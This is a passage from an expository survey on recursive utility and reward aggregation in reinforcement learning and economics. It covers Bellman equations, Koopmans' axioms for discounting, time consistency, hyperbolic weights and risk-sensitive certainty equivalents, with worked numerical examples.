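# Recursive Utility and the Aggregation of Rewards in Long-Horizon Sequential Decision-Making

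## Reward streams, value functions and the Bellman equation

Recursive utility values a sequence of rewards step by step, so the value of everything from today onward depends only on today's reward and the value of what comes after it. Economists developed the theory to describe how people weigh consumption now against consumption later. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards it receives, uses the same structure, mostly in one special form, the discounted sum. To compare long courses of action, both fields need a rule that turns the many rewards from each course into one value. There are many such rules. Different rules often make different courses best, and some make it hard for an agent to stick to a plan.

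### States, actions and rewards

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it as a loop in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the current state and chooses an action, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and enters a new state. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after action a in state s. Given s and a, this probability does not depend on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means here. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the modeler must include in the state everything about the past that affects the future.

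One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, the reward is −3, because somebody has to rescue the robot. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery. A policy, such as "search when high, recharge when low", is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy produces a reward stream, the sequence of rewards the robot receives, one for each step.

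Language models fit the same framework. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new state as the old text with that token added. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, when the model receives a single score.

Some tasks are divided into episodes, such as games of chess or runs through a maze, and everything starts afresh after each one. Other tasks, such as controlling an industrial process, continue without limit. For these, the choice of rule for combining rewards matters immediately, because a plain sum of endless rewards may be infinite.

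### The return and the value function

The return is the number into which the rewards from a given step onward are combined. Sutton and Barto allow it to be any specified function of the reward sequence, though they mostly use two. For tasks that end, the plain sum will do. For tasks that do not, they multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

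If the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, this sum is finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows the policy from then on. Splitting off the first reward gives a relation between the value of one state and the values of its successors:

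V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …)]

V(s) = r + γ E[V(s′)]

Here r is the expected first reward and s′ is the next state. The second line holds because the bracketed term is the return from s′, and the Markov property makes its expectation depend only on s′. This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the agent maximizes the right-hand side over the available actions.

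The Bellman equation replaces a sum over every possible future with one condition per state. Sutton and Barto illustrate it on a five-by-five grid where an agent wanders at random with γ = 0.9. The centre square has value 0.7, and its four neighbours have values 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. The neighbours average 0.75, and 0.9 times that is 0.675, which rounds to the centre's 0.7. Another square gives an immediate reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot near the edge, where bumping into the wall gives a reward of −1. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, exactly one set of values satisfies all the conditions, because looking one step ahead is a contraction, a map that brings any two guesses at the values closer together.

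### The same rewards, different rankings

None of this determines which rule to use. As an example, we use two streams that each end after three steps, A = (4, 0, 0) and B = (1, 1, 3). In the table, r is the current step's reward and v is the value of the rest of the stream.

| Rule | Today's value | A | B | Better stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | r + v | 4 | 5 | B |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | r + 0.9v | 4 | 4.33 | B |
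| Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | r + 0.5v | 4 | 2.25 | A |
| Maximum | max(r, v) | 4 | 3 | A |
| Minimum | min(r, v) | 0 | 1 | B |

An agent that can bring about either stream will act differently under different rules, even if its rewards stay the same. Even among discounted sums, the choice depends on the discount factor γ, which practitioners often pick for convenience. The ranking flips at a γ of about 0.85.

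The formula in the second column is the aggregator, the function that computes today's value from today's reward and the value of what follows. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, point out that many rules have this form and that each yields its own counterpart of the Bellman equation. Some rules need to track more than one number. An average, for instance, needs a running sum and a count, with a division at the end. They propose keeping the rewards unchanged and changing the aggregator to suit the task, for example to the maximum when searching for the single most effective drug compound, or to the minimum when the worst moment matters most.

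The same preference can often be expressed either through the rewards or through how they are aggregated. Sutton and Barto describe a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with the return defined as a plain sum of rewards. The robot shows no improvement because an escape after ten thousand steps is worth as much as an escape after ten. Discounting would fix this, and so would a reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze.

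A common convention treats a finished episode as an endless run of zero rewards. This leaves every sum unchanged but can distort other aggregates. Here it lowers B's minimum reward from 1 to 0, which removes B's advantage over A.

### Axioms and representation theorems

Another approach is to start from the ranking instead of comparing formulas. An axiom here is a condition on a ranking, for example that anyone who ranks X above Y and Y above Z also ranks X above Z. A representation theorem shows that any ranking that meets a given list of axioms must agree with a formula of a particular kind, and usually also that every formula of that kind gives a ranking that meets the axioms.

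The best-known case, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns lotteries, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) goes through its four axioms. Completeness requires that for every pair of lotteries, either one is preferred or the two are equally good. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Continuity requires that for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For example, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip, with the same odds, between a banana and chocolate. A ranking satisfies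 all four axioms if and only if it orders lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

A critic of expected utility now has to say which of four fairly plain axioms fails, and a defender has to justify those axioms instead of one formula. The theorem assigns utility to whole histories, not a reward to each step, and Bowling and colleagues note that a reward derived from this utility may depend on everything that has happened so far. Expressing utility as today's reward plus discounted future value requires a further axiom about time. For streams without uncertainty, the starting point is the set of postulates in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960).

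"Ordinal" in that title means that only the order of the values matters, so any increasing transformation of them works equally well. With cardinal utility, the differences between values also matter, so only the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely. Expected utility requires cardinal utility.

### Separability, stationarity and dynamic consistency

Three conditions about time recur throughout the subject, and writers often conflate them. Separability means that the ranking of possible futures does not depend on rewards already received. Stationarity means that adding the same first reward to the front of two streams, which delays both by one step, does not change their ranking. Dynamic consistency, which many economists call time consistency, means that a plan that is best when made is still best when the time comes to carry it out.

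The streams A and B are enough to distinguish the conditions. The maximum violates separability. After a reward of 0, A is still better than B, but after a reward of 5 the two are equally good, because neither contains a reward greater than 5.

Now suppose an agent counts the immediate reward in full and every later reward at half. A is worth 4 and B is worth 1 + ½ + 1½ = 3, so the agent prefers A. If we put the same reward x in front of both, A is worth x + 2 and B is worth x + 2.5, so the agent prefers B. Stationarity fails because adding x reverses the preference. Separability still holds because x adds the same amount to both totals, so its value doesn't affect the comparison.

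Whether this agent is dynamically consistent depends on how it weights rewards one step later, which the rule does not specify. If it reapplies the rule, it counts the next reward in full and switches from its plan to A. If it keeps the weights it assigned at the start, every remaining reward still counts half, so it values B at 2.5 and A at 2 and follows its original plan.

The missing condition is time invariance, which means applying the same rule at every date, with time measured from that date. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, extend the point to whole streams and quote a 1964 paper by Koopmans and co-authors, who warned that their postulates concern "only one ordering", the one that guides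 decisions in the present. A discounted sum with a fixed γ, applied anew at each step, has all three properties, which is probably why they are easy to confuse.

Stationarity and time consistency can differ in people's choices. Halevy asked students to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, both for the present and for some weeks ahead, and then had them make the later choice again when its date arrived. More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences, so a taste for immediate rewards cannot fully explain why people break their plans.

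The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks stationarity has no intuitive appeal of its own. He gives an example of preferences about wine that violate stationarity, even though the person and their later self agree on whether wine on day 10 is better than none. There is a much stronger case that a sensible agent ought to satisfy dynamic consistency, since an agent without it can make plans that it will itself overturn.

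Averaging over discount factors also breaks stationarity. A committee with one patient member (γ = 0.9) and one impatient member (γ = 0.5) might value each stream at the average of their two discounted sums. It then prefers A to B, 4 to 3.29, but if both streams are delayed by three steps of zero reward, it prefers B, 1.719 to 1.708. Millner and Heal show that such a mixture stays dynamically consistent only if each member's weight changes over time in proportion to the powers of that member's discount factor, so that the patient member's weight gradually dominates. With fixed weights, the committee's preferences are time invariant, but it will reverse some of its own plans.

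### The objective and the training algorithm

These conditions all concern whether an objective is coherent. Whether a training algorithm pursues that objective is a separate question, and neither property guarantees the other.

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters along the gradient of the return, the direction that raises it. For a discounted return, the correct formula multiplies the contribution of step t by γ^t. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, observe that many implementations omit this factor while still discounting the rewards that follow each action. They prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

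In the counterexample, the agent moves from a first state to a second with probability p₁, and there it earns 1 with probability p₂; otherwise it earns nothing. The expected discounted return is γp₁p₂, with slope γp₂ in p₁ and slope γp₁ in p₂. Leaving out the factor changes the slope in p₂ to p₁. For any smooth function, the rate at which the first slope changes with p₂ must equal the rate at which the second changes with p₁. Here those rates are γ and 1, so no smooth function has these slopes when γ < 1.

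In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, γ is 0 and a single parameter sets the probability of one action in every state. In the first state, that action earns 2 more than the alternative. In the second, it earns 4 less immediately but 196 more by the end of the episode. The action is therefore better both with and without discounting. The faulty update adds up the immediate effects, +2 and −4, and drives the probability of the action towards zero, which gives the worst possible policy with or without discounting. They also looked at eight papers behind widely used algorithms and found that only one acknowledged leaving out the factor.

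The problem disappears at γ = 1, which Yang and colleagues report is the common setting for language models, but a different gap appears there. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study training in which each answer is either right or wrong. The algorithms they compare sample several answers to a question, weight each one, and make those with higher weights more likely. Designers usually justify the weights as a way to reduce noise, but Davis and Recht show that the weights change the objective. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the basic method, REINFORCE, maximises the average of p over questions. Training only on the correct answers approximately maximises the average of log p, and the popular method GRPO approximately maximises the average of the arcsine of the square root of p.

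All three functions rise with p, so for a single question they favour the same policy. Across many questions, they weight the questions differently. If the model gets one question right 1% of the time and another half the time, a small gain in p on the harder question counts the same as an equal gain on the easier one under REINFORCE, about 5 times as much under the idealised form of GRPO, and 50 times as much under the logarithm. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would reach the same optimum under all of them, but for a model that cannot, the weights affect which questions it gets right.

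## Koopmans' axioms: when a ranking of reward streams can be computed recursively

The Bellman equation works for the discounted sum because the future affects today's value through a single number, the value of the rest of the stream. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out which other rankings of streams have this property. He was studying impatience, the preference for early satisfactions that Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk had earlier attributed to people. He wanted to know whether impatience is an extra assumption or already follows from simpler conditions on a ranking of infinite streams. The axioms were a by-product, but Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, consider them the reason the paper became a classic.

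### The five postulates

Write (r, X) for the stream that starts with reward r and continues with the stream X, and let U be a function that gives better streams higher numbers. Gonçalo Fonseca lists the postulates in HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, part of an online history of economic thought. In the notation used here they are:

1. **Continuity.** For every stream X and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that U(Y) lies within ε of U(X) whenever each reward in Y lies within δ of the matching reward in X. Small changes in the rewards make only small changes in value. (Koopmans' own version is slightly stronger: one δ has to serve for all streams that are exactly as good as X.)
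2. **Sensitivity.** There are rewards r and r′ and a stream X with U(r, X) ≠ U(r′, X). The first reward sometimes matters.
3. **Separability.** If U(r, X) ≥ U(r′, X), then U(r, Y) ≥ U(r′, Y) for every Y. If U(r, X) ≥ U(r, Y), then U(r′, X) ≥ U(r′, Y) for every r′. The ranking of first rewards does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of futures does not depend on the first reward.
4. **Stationarity.** U(r, X) ≥ U(r, Y) if and only if U(X) ≥ U(Y).
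5. **Best and worst streams.** There are streams B and C with U(C) ≤ U(X) ≤ U(B) for every X.

Koopmans required stationarity for only one first reward r. Separability then extends it to all of them.

Sensitivity rules out the long-run average, because no single reward changes that average. Fonseca sees an ethical point in this, since Koopmans had a social planner in mind and each step could be a generation. Without sensitivity, the planner could ignore the first generation's loss and starve it for a tiny gain to all later ones.

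With infinitely many steps, whether a ranking is continuous depends on what counts as a small change to a reward stream. Koopmans measured the difference between two streams by the largest gap between their rewards at any step. Another option is to call two streams close when their rewards are close over a long enough opening stretch, whatever happens later. Becker and Boyd (2002), in *Recursive Utility*, explain that continuity in this second sense forces a strong form of impatience, because rewards far enough away can then have almost no effect. They cite Peter Diamond's 1965 theorem that no ranking continuous in this sense can both treat all steps equally and place a stream higher whenever any of its rewards improves.

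### From the postulates to an aggregator

The proof in Becker and Boyd's survey takes an arbitrary stream X₀ as a fixed reference and defines u(r) = U(r, X₀), the value of getting r first and X₀ afterwards.

If u(r) = u(r′), then r and r′ are equally good when followed by X₀, and by separability when followed by any other stream. A stream's first reward r therefore affects U(r, X) only through u(r).

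Now suppose two streams have U(X) = U(Y). By stationarity, U(r, X) = U(r, Y) for every r. The rest of the stream therefore affects U(r, X) only through the number U(X). Together these give

U(r, X) = W(u(r), U(X))

for some function W, the aggregator. It is increasing in both arguments. If u(r) > u(r′), then r must beat r′ in front of every stream, because a tie or a reversal in front of even one stream would carry over to X₀ by separability. A better future also makes a strictly better stream, because stationarity holds in both directions. Continuity of U makes W continuous, and the postulate about best and worst streams plays no part.

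Conversely, if U has an aggregator that is strictly increasing in both arguments, then U satisfies separability and stationarity. A weakly increasing aggregator is not enough. For example, the minimum has the aggregator min(r, v), but a first reward of 0 makes an endless run of 5s no better than an endless run of 3s. An agent can therefore compute the minimum step by step even though it violates Koopmans' postulates.

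### What the discounted sum needs in addition

Nothing so far requires W to be a sum. The discounted sum is the special case W = u(r) + γv, where v is the value of the rest of the stream, but it is hard to tell from an aggregator's formula whether it is equivalent to this case. For example, if rewards are positive, W = r·v^γ gives a value whose logarithm is log r₁ + γ log r₂ + γ² log r₃ + …, so it ranks streams exactly as a discounted sum does. Since U is only ordinal, any test for whether an aggregator is equivalent to a discounted sum has to be based on how it ranks streams.

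The missing condition is that the first two steps are separable from the rest. For all rewards a, b, c and d and all streams X and Y,

(a, b, X) is at least as good as (c, d, X) if and only if (a, b, Y) is at least as good as (c, d, Y).

Bleichrodt and colleagues use the term initial-tradeoff independence for the condition that an agent's tradeoff between today's reward and tomorrow's does not depend on later rewards. Koopmans added a condition of this kind in a 1972 paper and obtained the discounted sum.

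Bleichrodt and colleagues first use stationarity to extend the condition to later steps. If the trade-off between steps 1 and 2 is independent of all other rewards, so is the trade-off between steps 2 and 3, between steps 3 and 4, and so on. Because these pairs overlap, a theorem by the economist William Gorman implies that every set of steps is separable. This gives an additive formula V₁(r₁) + V₂(r₂) + V₃(r₃) + …, at first only for streams that are constant from some step onward.

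Stationarity then fixes the weights. Putting the same reward in front of every stream moves all other rewards one step back, so V₂(r₁) + V₃(r₂) + … has to rank streams in the same way as V₁(r₁) + V₂(r₂) + …. Two additive formulas for one ranking can differ only by a common positive factor and by added constants. Hence V₂ is γ times V₁, V₃ is γ times V₂, and so on with the same γ. Writing u for V₁ gives

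u(r₁) + γu(r₂) + γ²u(r₃) + …

We still need to show that γ is below 1. If a stream gives the reward a forever from some step onward, the value R(a) of that tail must satisfy R(a) = u(a) + γR(a). If γ = 1, then u(a) is zero for every a, which contradicts sensitivity. If γ > 1, then R(a) = u(a)/(1 − γ), which falls as u(a) rises. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe an agent with γ > 1 that prefers cake to bread on any finite number of days, but bread to cake for an infinite lifetime. We can rule out this agent by requiring that better rewards never make a stream worse.

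### When impatience depends on the reward

Larry Epstein and J. Allan Hynes proposed a rule in 1983 that has an aggregator but violates the two-step condition. Give each reward a factor a = e^(−u(r)), where u is positive and increasing, so that a lies between 0 and 1 and a higher reward has a lower factor. The value of a stream is

U = −(a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃ + …)

Factoring out a₁ gives W = −a(1 − v), or −a + a·v. (Becker and Boyd print 1 + v instead of 1 − v, which must be a slip, since a better future would then lower the value.) Here a multiplies the future value v, so an agent with a high reward today gives less weight to tomorrow.

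The table compares two ways of spending the first two steps, each followed by a good or a poor future. Every reward has the factor 0.5 in the good future, so v = −1, and 0.8 in the poor one, so v = −4.

| Factors in the first two steps | Good future | Poor future |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 0.8 | −1.30 | −2.50 |
| 0.6, then 0.6 | −1.32 | −2.40 |

The uneven pair is better than the even pair before a good future but worse before a poor one. The product of the two factors, 0.40 for the uneven pair and 0.36 for the even one, multiplies everything that follows, so the smaller product is better when the future is poor. A discounted sum cannot produce this reversal, so no rescaling of U turns the rule into a discounted sum. Separability and stationarity still hold because W is strictly increasing.

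The rule belongs to a wider family, W = u(r) + β(r)v, in which the discount factor β depends on the current reward. Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson argued in 1964 for letting time preference vary with consumption, and Hirofumi Uzawa introduced the continuous-time version of this family in 1968. HET Website's *Varying Time Preference* calls both arguments quite persuasive.

Economists had practical reasons to want a discount factor that can vary. Becker and Boyd point out that, with a constant discount factor, a consumer who faces a fixed interest rate will try to save or borrow without limit unless the rate exactly matches the consumer's impatience. In an economy of several households with different discount factors, the most patient household eventually owns all the capital, while the others spend their wages on interest.

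*Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology* (Beals and Koopmans, 1967) defines a discount factor for any smooth aggregator W. The factor α(x) is how much W rises per unit increase in future value, measured at a constant stream of x. It lies between 0 and 1 under the paper's assumptions, but it can change with x. In the paper's model of a growing economy, capital z yields net output f(z), and the best plan adds to capital when α(f(z))·(1 + f′(z)) is above 1 and runs it down when the product is below 1. If α is constant and returns to capital diminish strictly, the product equals 1 at no more than one level of capital, so every economy with the same technology has the same long-run outcome. If α varies, there can be several such levels, and the long-run outcome can depend on the economy's starting capital.

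### How much impatience the postulates imply

Koopmans' definition of impatience is that an agent prefers to have the better of two rewards first. If G is better than B, and v is the value of everything after them, this means

W(u(G), W(u(B), v)) > W(u(B), W(u(G), v))

For a discounted sum, the difference between the two sides is (1 − γ)(u(G) − u(B)), which is always positive. The Epstein–Hynes rule also satisfies the condition, because the two sides differ only in the first reward's factor.

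For an arbitrary aggregator, alternating streams show where impatience comes from. Let p be the value of G, B, G, B, … and q the value of B, G, B, G, …. Each stream is the other with one reward in front, so p = W(u(G), q) and q = W(u(B), p). Suppose p were no greater than q. Then

p = W(u(G), q) > W(u(B), q) ≥ W(u(B), p) = q,

a contradiction. So p > q, and the agent prefers the stream that starts with the good reward, even though nobody has assumed any discounting. The existence of a value for infinite streams, together with an increasing W, is enough. Koopmans proved impatience for broad classes of streams, but not for every possible v.

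In 1964, Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson added the idea of time perspective, that putting the same reward in front of two streams brings their values closer together. Under a discounted sum, the gap shrinks by the factor γ, and under the Epstein–Hynes rule, it shrinks by a factor a that depends on the added reward. Fonseca motivates the idea by noting that the delayed streams have a step in common and so ought to differ less. This is weak support, since an undiscounted sum over finitely many steps leaves the gap unchanged. An increasing transformation of U also preserves the ranking but can widen a gap that had shrunk, so time perspective can only be a claim that the gap shrinks on some suitably chosen scale.

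Koopmans' axioms led to discounting, but according to *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, his writings of 1964 and 1972 show that he was quite uncomfortable with the case for it.

### Unbounded rewards

Koopmans never specified which streams the ranking covers. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that if it covers every stream, his postulates force u to be bounded, even without the one about best and worst streams. This rules out the simplest case, u(r) = r with no upper limit on rewards.

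Suppose that rewards can be any non-negative number, that a higher reward is always better, and that the values of U fill an interval, as Koopmans assumed. Then every stream has a finite discounted sum, so u must be bounded. If u were unbounded, we could build a stream with an infinite sum by choosing each reward so that u(r_t) exceeds 1/γ^(t−1), which makes every step add more than 1. To see why no stream can have an infinite sum, suppose that some did. They would beat every stream with a finite sum, so the finite sums would occupy the lower part of the interval and the infinite sums the upper part. Neither part would be empty, since constant streams have finite sums. The point where the parts meet would have to belong to one of them, so there would be either a best stream with a finite sum or a worst stream with an infinite sum. Neither can exist, because raising the first reward of a finite-sum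 stream gives a better stream whose sum is still finite, and lowering a positive reward of an infinite-sum stream gives a worse stream whose sum is still infinite.

Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the ranking cover fewer streams. They require only that it include all streams that are eventually constant, and they add two conditions for the streams it covers. Constant-equivalence requires that some constant stream be as good as the given one. Tail robustness requires that if a stream is better than getting b forever, it stay better when b replaces everything after step T, for all large enough T. The same must hold with "worse" in place of "better". With these conditions, initial-tradeoff independence, stationarity, sensitivity and a mild form of continuity hold if and only if the ranking follows a discounted sum. The ranking determines γ uniquely and u up to its zero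 point and unit, so an ordinal ranking of streams yields a cardinal measure of rewards.

Both added conditions refer only to preferences. Admitting exactly the streams whose discounted sum is finite would be simpler, but it would build the discounted-sum formula into the axioms meant to justify it. Tail robustness limits how patient an agent can be. If rewards may grow by 5% per step and u(r) = r, it requires 1.05γ < 1, so γ must be below about 0.952. This problem does not arise when rewards are bounded, as they usually are in reinforcement learning.

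### Hyperbolic weights

Experiments with people and animals often suggest hyperbolic weights, which fall quickly at first and slowly later, such as 1/(1 + t) for a reward t steps away. An agent that uses these weights prefers 10 now to 16 one step later, because the 16 is worth only 8. If both rewards move four steps further away, the 10 is worth 10/5 = 2 and the 16 is worth 16/6 ≈ 2.67, so the agent now prefers the 16, which violates stationarity.

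No aggregator can reproduce this rule. The streams (8, 0, 0, …) and (0, 16, 0, …) both have the value 8. With a reward of 0 added in front, their values become 8/2 = 4 and 16/3 ≈ 5.33. A function W would have to return both of these values from the same inputs, a first reward of 0 and a future worth 8.

Hyperbolic discounting is additive but not recursive, since it computes a weighted sum of rewards that a Bellman equation cannot reproduce. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) attributes this to the way the weights fail to multiply across delays. A Bellman equation discounts the future one step at a time, so the weight for a two-step delay must be the square of the weight for one step. Geometric weights meet this condition, but hyperbolic weights of ½ for one step and ⅓ for two steps do not, because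 the square of ½ is ¼.

### Stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency

One choice, between 10 and 16 one step later, is enough to show how Halevy's three conditions fit together. The agent faces it on three occasions:

- **Today's choice:** the agent decides on day 0 about rewards on days 0 and 1.
- **The plan:** the agent decides on day 0 about rewards on days 4 and 5.
- **The later choice:** the agent decides on day 4 about rewards on days 4 and 5.

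Stationarity means today's choice agrees with the plan. Time invariance means today's choice agrees with the later choice. Dynamic consistency means the plan agrees with the later choice. Halevy states each condition as an "if and only if" between two judgments that the payments are equally good, for all pairs of payments, delays and dates. Any two conditions therefore imply the third, because two judgments that each agree with the remaining one also agree with each other.

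Each condition can also hold alone. In Halevy's main experiment, 117 students made these three decisions between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. The last column gives the number who showed each pattern.

| Weights | Today's choice | Plan | Later choice | Conditions met | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 on every day | 10 | 10 | 10 | all three | 41 |
| 1/(1 + t), t counted afresh each day | 10 | 16 | 10 | time invariance | 12 |
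| 1/(1 + t), t counted from day 0 | 10 | 16 | 16 | dynamic consistency | 15 |
| γ = 0.5 on day 0, γ = 0.7 on day 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 | stationarity | 25 |

The other 24 students met none of the conditions, which is possible because they could name more than two amounts. The second row is the standard account of people who break their plans, in which they have the same taste for immediate rewards every day. Only 12 students fit this pattern, and 3 of them were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones. In a second experiment the figure was 5 out of 59. Halevy suspects that a shortage of cash explains some of the changes between the two dates, because about a third of the students whose choices changed over time took every immediate payment on one of the lists.

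Halevy adds in a footnote that the definitions impose no separability. Schwarz disputes this in *Time consistency and stationarity*, arguing that asking whether someone prefers one payment on day 4 to another on day 5, without specifying the rest of the stream, already assumes that the rest makes no difference. In the wine example the rest does make a difference, including the part in the past. The objection seems right in principle, though it matters less for small sums of money than for wine.

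Koopmans' postulates guarantee stationarity, but not time invariance or dynamic consistency. If an agent also applies the same U on every date, its preferences are time invariant, and dynamic consistency follows. Becker and Rincón-Zapatero (2024) describe recursive utility as stationary, time consistent and time invariant in this sense.

### Which weights keep an agent to its plans

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, settled the matter for weighted sums. They let the weights change as the agent ages. Write w_k(t) for the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant c_k with

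w_k(t) = c_k · w₁(t) for all t ≥ k

The later weights must be a positive multiple of the original weights. This is sufficient because multiplying all weights by a positive number changes no ranking. It is also necessary. If two rewards at different steps are equally good under the original weights, and the ratio between those steps' weights later changes, then a small adjustment to the reward sizes produces a choice on which the agent reverses its preference.

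If the weights depend only on the delay, they must be geometric, meaning that each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955.

More ways of weighting rewards are consistent if the weights can depend on the date. An agent that counts all rewards up to step 100 equally and ignores the rest is consistent. So is an agent that weights rewards hyperbolically, with delay always measured from day 0. It can even compute values step by step, multiplying the value of the future by ½ on day 0, by ⅔ on day 1, by ¾ on day 2, and so on, but this requires an aggregator that changes with the date.

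A horizon that moves along with the agent is inconsistent. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows while it waits: ½ at the first step, ⅔ at the second, ¾ at the third. An agent that considers only the current step and the next always plans to collect the larger reward at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 collects ¾ at the third step. Game-playing programs often have a moving horizon because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think that serious failures are rare there because few games have such a reward structure.

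Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most the sum of the changes in the weights from one step to the next, plus a remainder that can be made small. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors in a geometric discount factor, therefore cause little loss.

An agent that knows its weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that a policy always exists from which no single self wants to deviate, provided that rewards in the distant future matter little enough. The waiting example has two such policies, one that collects at any odd step and one that collects at any even step. The odd policy gives ½ at once and the even one gives ⅔ a step later, so the first self would choose the even one. But later selves may disagree about which policy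 to follow, and Lattimore and Hutter take this as another reason to use consistent weights.

### Training agents with hyperbolic weights

Hyperbolic weights rule out an ordinary Bellman equation, but *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to train with them. The average of γ^t over all γ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t), the hyperbolic weight. Each discount factor γ has its own Bellman equation, so a neural network can learn the value of each action under many discount factors at once. A weighted average of these values approximates the hyperbolic value. This amounts to the committee from the previous section with one member for every discount factor.

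Their reason for wanting such weights comes from a 1998 paper by the biologist Peter Sozou. Suppose an agent doesn't discount but may die at any step. If the risk is constant and known, the chance of surviving t steps is γ^t for some γ, and the agent should act as if it discounted geometrically. If the risk is constant but unknown, the chance of survival is an average of γ^t over the possible values of γ. For one natural prior over the risk, an exponential distribution with mean k, this average equals 1/(1 + kt).

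Fedus and colleagues tested this in a small environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i has length i² and a reward of i at the end, and the risk of dying on the way varies between episodes. With the right k, hyperbolic values matched the true path values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.57 for single discount factors. An agent with a single discount factor of γ = 0.975 still chose the correct path. When the risk came from a uniform distribution, the hyperbolic agent was only slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266.

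The argument from unknown risk justifies hyperbolic weights only if the agent counts time from the start, rather than beginning again with 1/(1 + kt) at every step. An agent that is still alive on day 4 has learned that the risk is probably low. With k = 1, its chance of surviving one more step is now (1/6)/(1/5) = 5/6. A reward of 16 on day 5 is then worth about 13.3, which beats 10 on day 4, so the agent keeps to its plan. Its weights are the day-0 weights on a new scale, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires. Millner and Heal found the same for committees, in which the weight of the patient members has to grow over time. The path experiment can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of agent, because it involves only one decision.

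Fedus and colleagues then tested Atari video games, where the agent does begin again at every step. Their hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong agent at the time, on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. A version that learned values for all the discount factors but acted on only one of them did about equally well. Acting on hyperbolic values therefore added nothing significant, and the improvement came from learning several horizons at once, which gave the network more to predict.

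## Adding uncertainty: Kreps–Porteus and Epstein–Zin utility

Koopmans' postulates rank streams whose rewards are all known in advance. When chance enters, the value of what follows may turn out high or low, so the aggregator W(r, v) no longer has a single number v to work with. The agent first has to reduce tomorrow's uncertain value V′ to a certainty equivalent, the sure value that it judges as good as the uncertain one. The recursion becomes

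V = W(r, CE(V′))

W describes how the agent trades off the present against the future, and CE describes how it treats risk. Backus, Routledge and Zin call W the time aggregator in their survey of such preferences. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the expected value as its certainty equivalent, so the agent is risk-neutral in V.

A common alternative is the entropic certainty equivalent,

CE(X) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)]

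where a larger θ > 0 means more aversion to risk. A coin toss that pays 10 or 0 is worth close to 5 when θ is tiny, 2.83 when θ = 0.2 and 0.69 when θ = 1. The exponential is largest for the worst outcomes, so these dominate the average.

Suppose an agent with V = r + 0.9·CE(V′) and θ = 0.2 receives either 10 or 0 at step 1, and again at step 2. If a separate coin determines each payment, the two payments are together worth 4.84 at step 0. If one coin determines both, they are worth 3.02. An agent that maximises the expected discounted sum values both cases at 8.55, because that sum depends only on the expected reward at each step. The dislike of persistent good or bad luck is called correlation aversion, and *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) connects it with preferences about when uncertainty is resolved.

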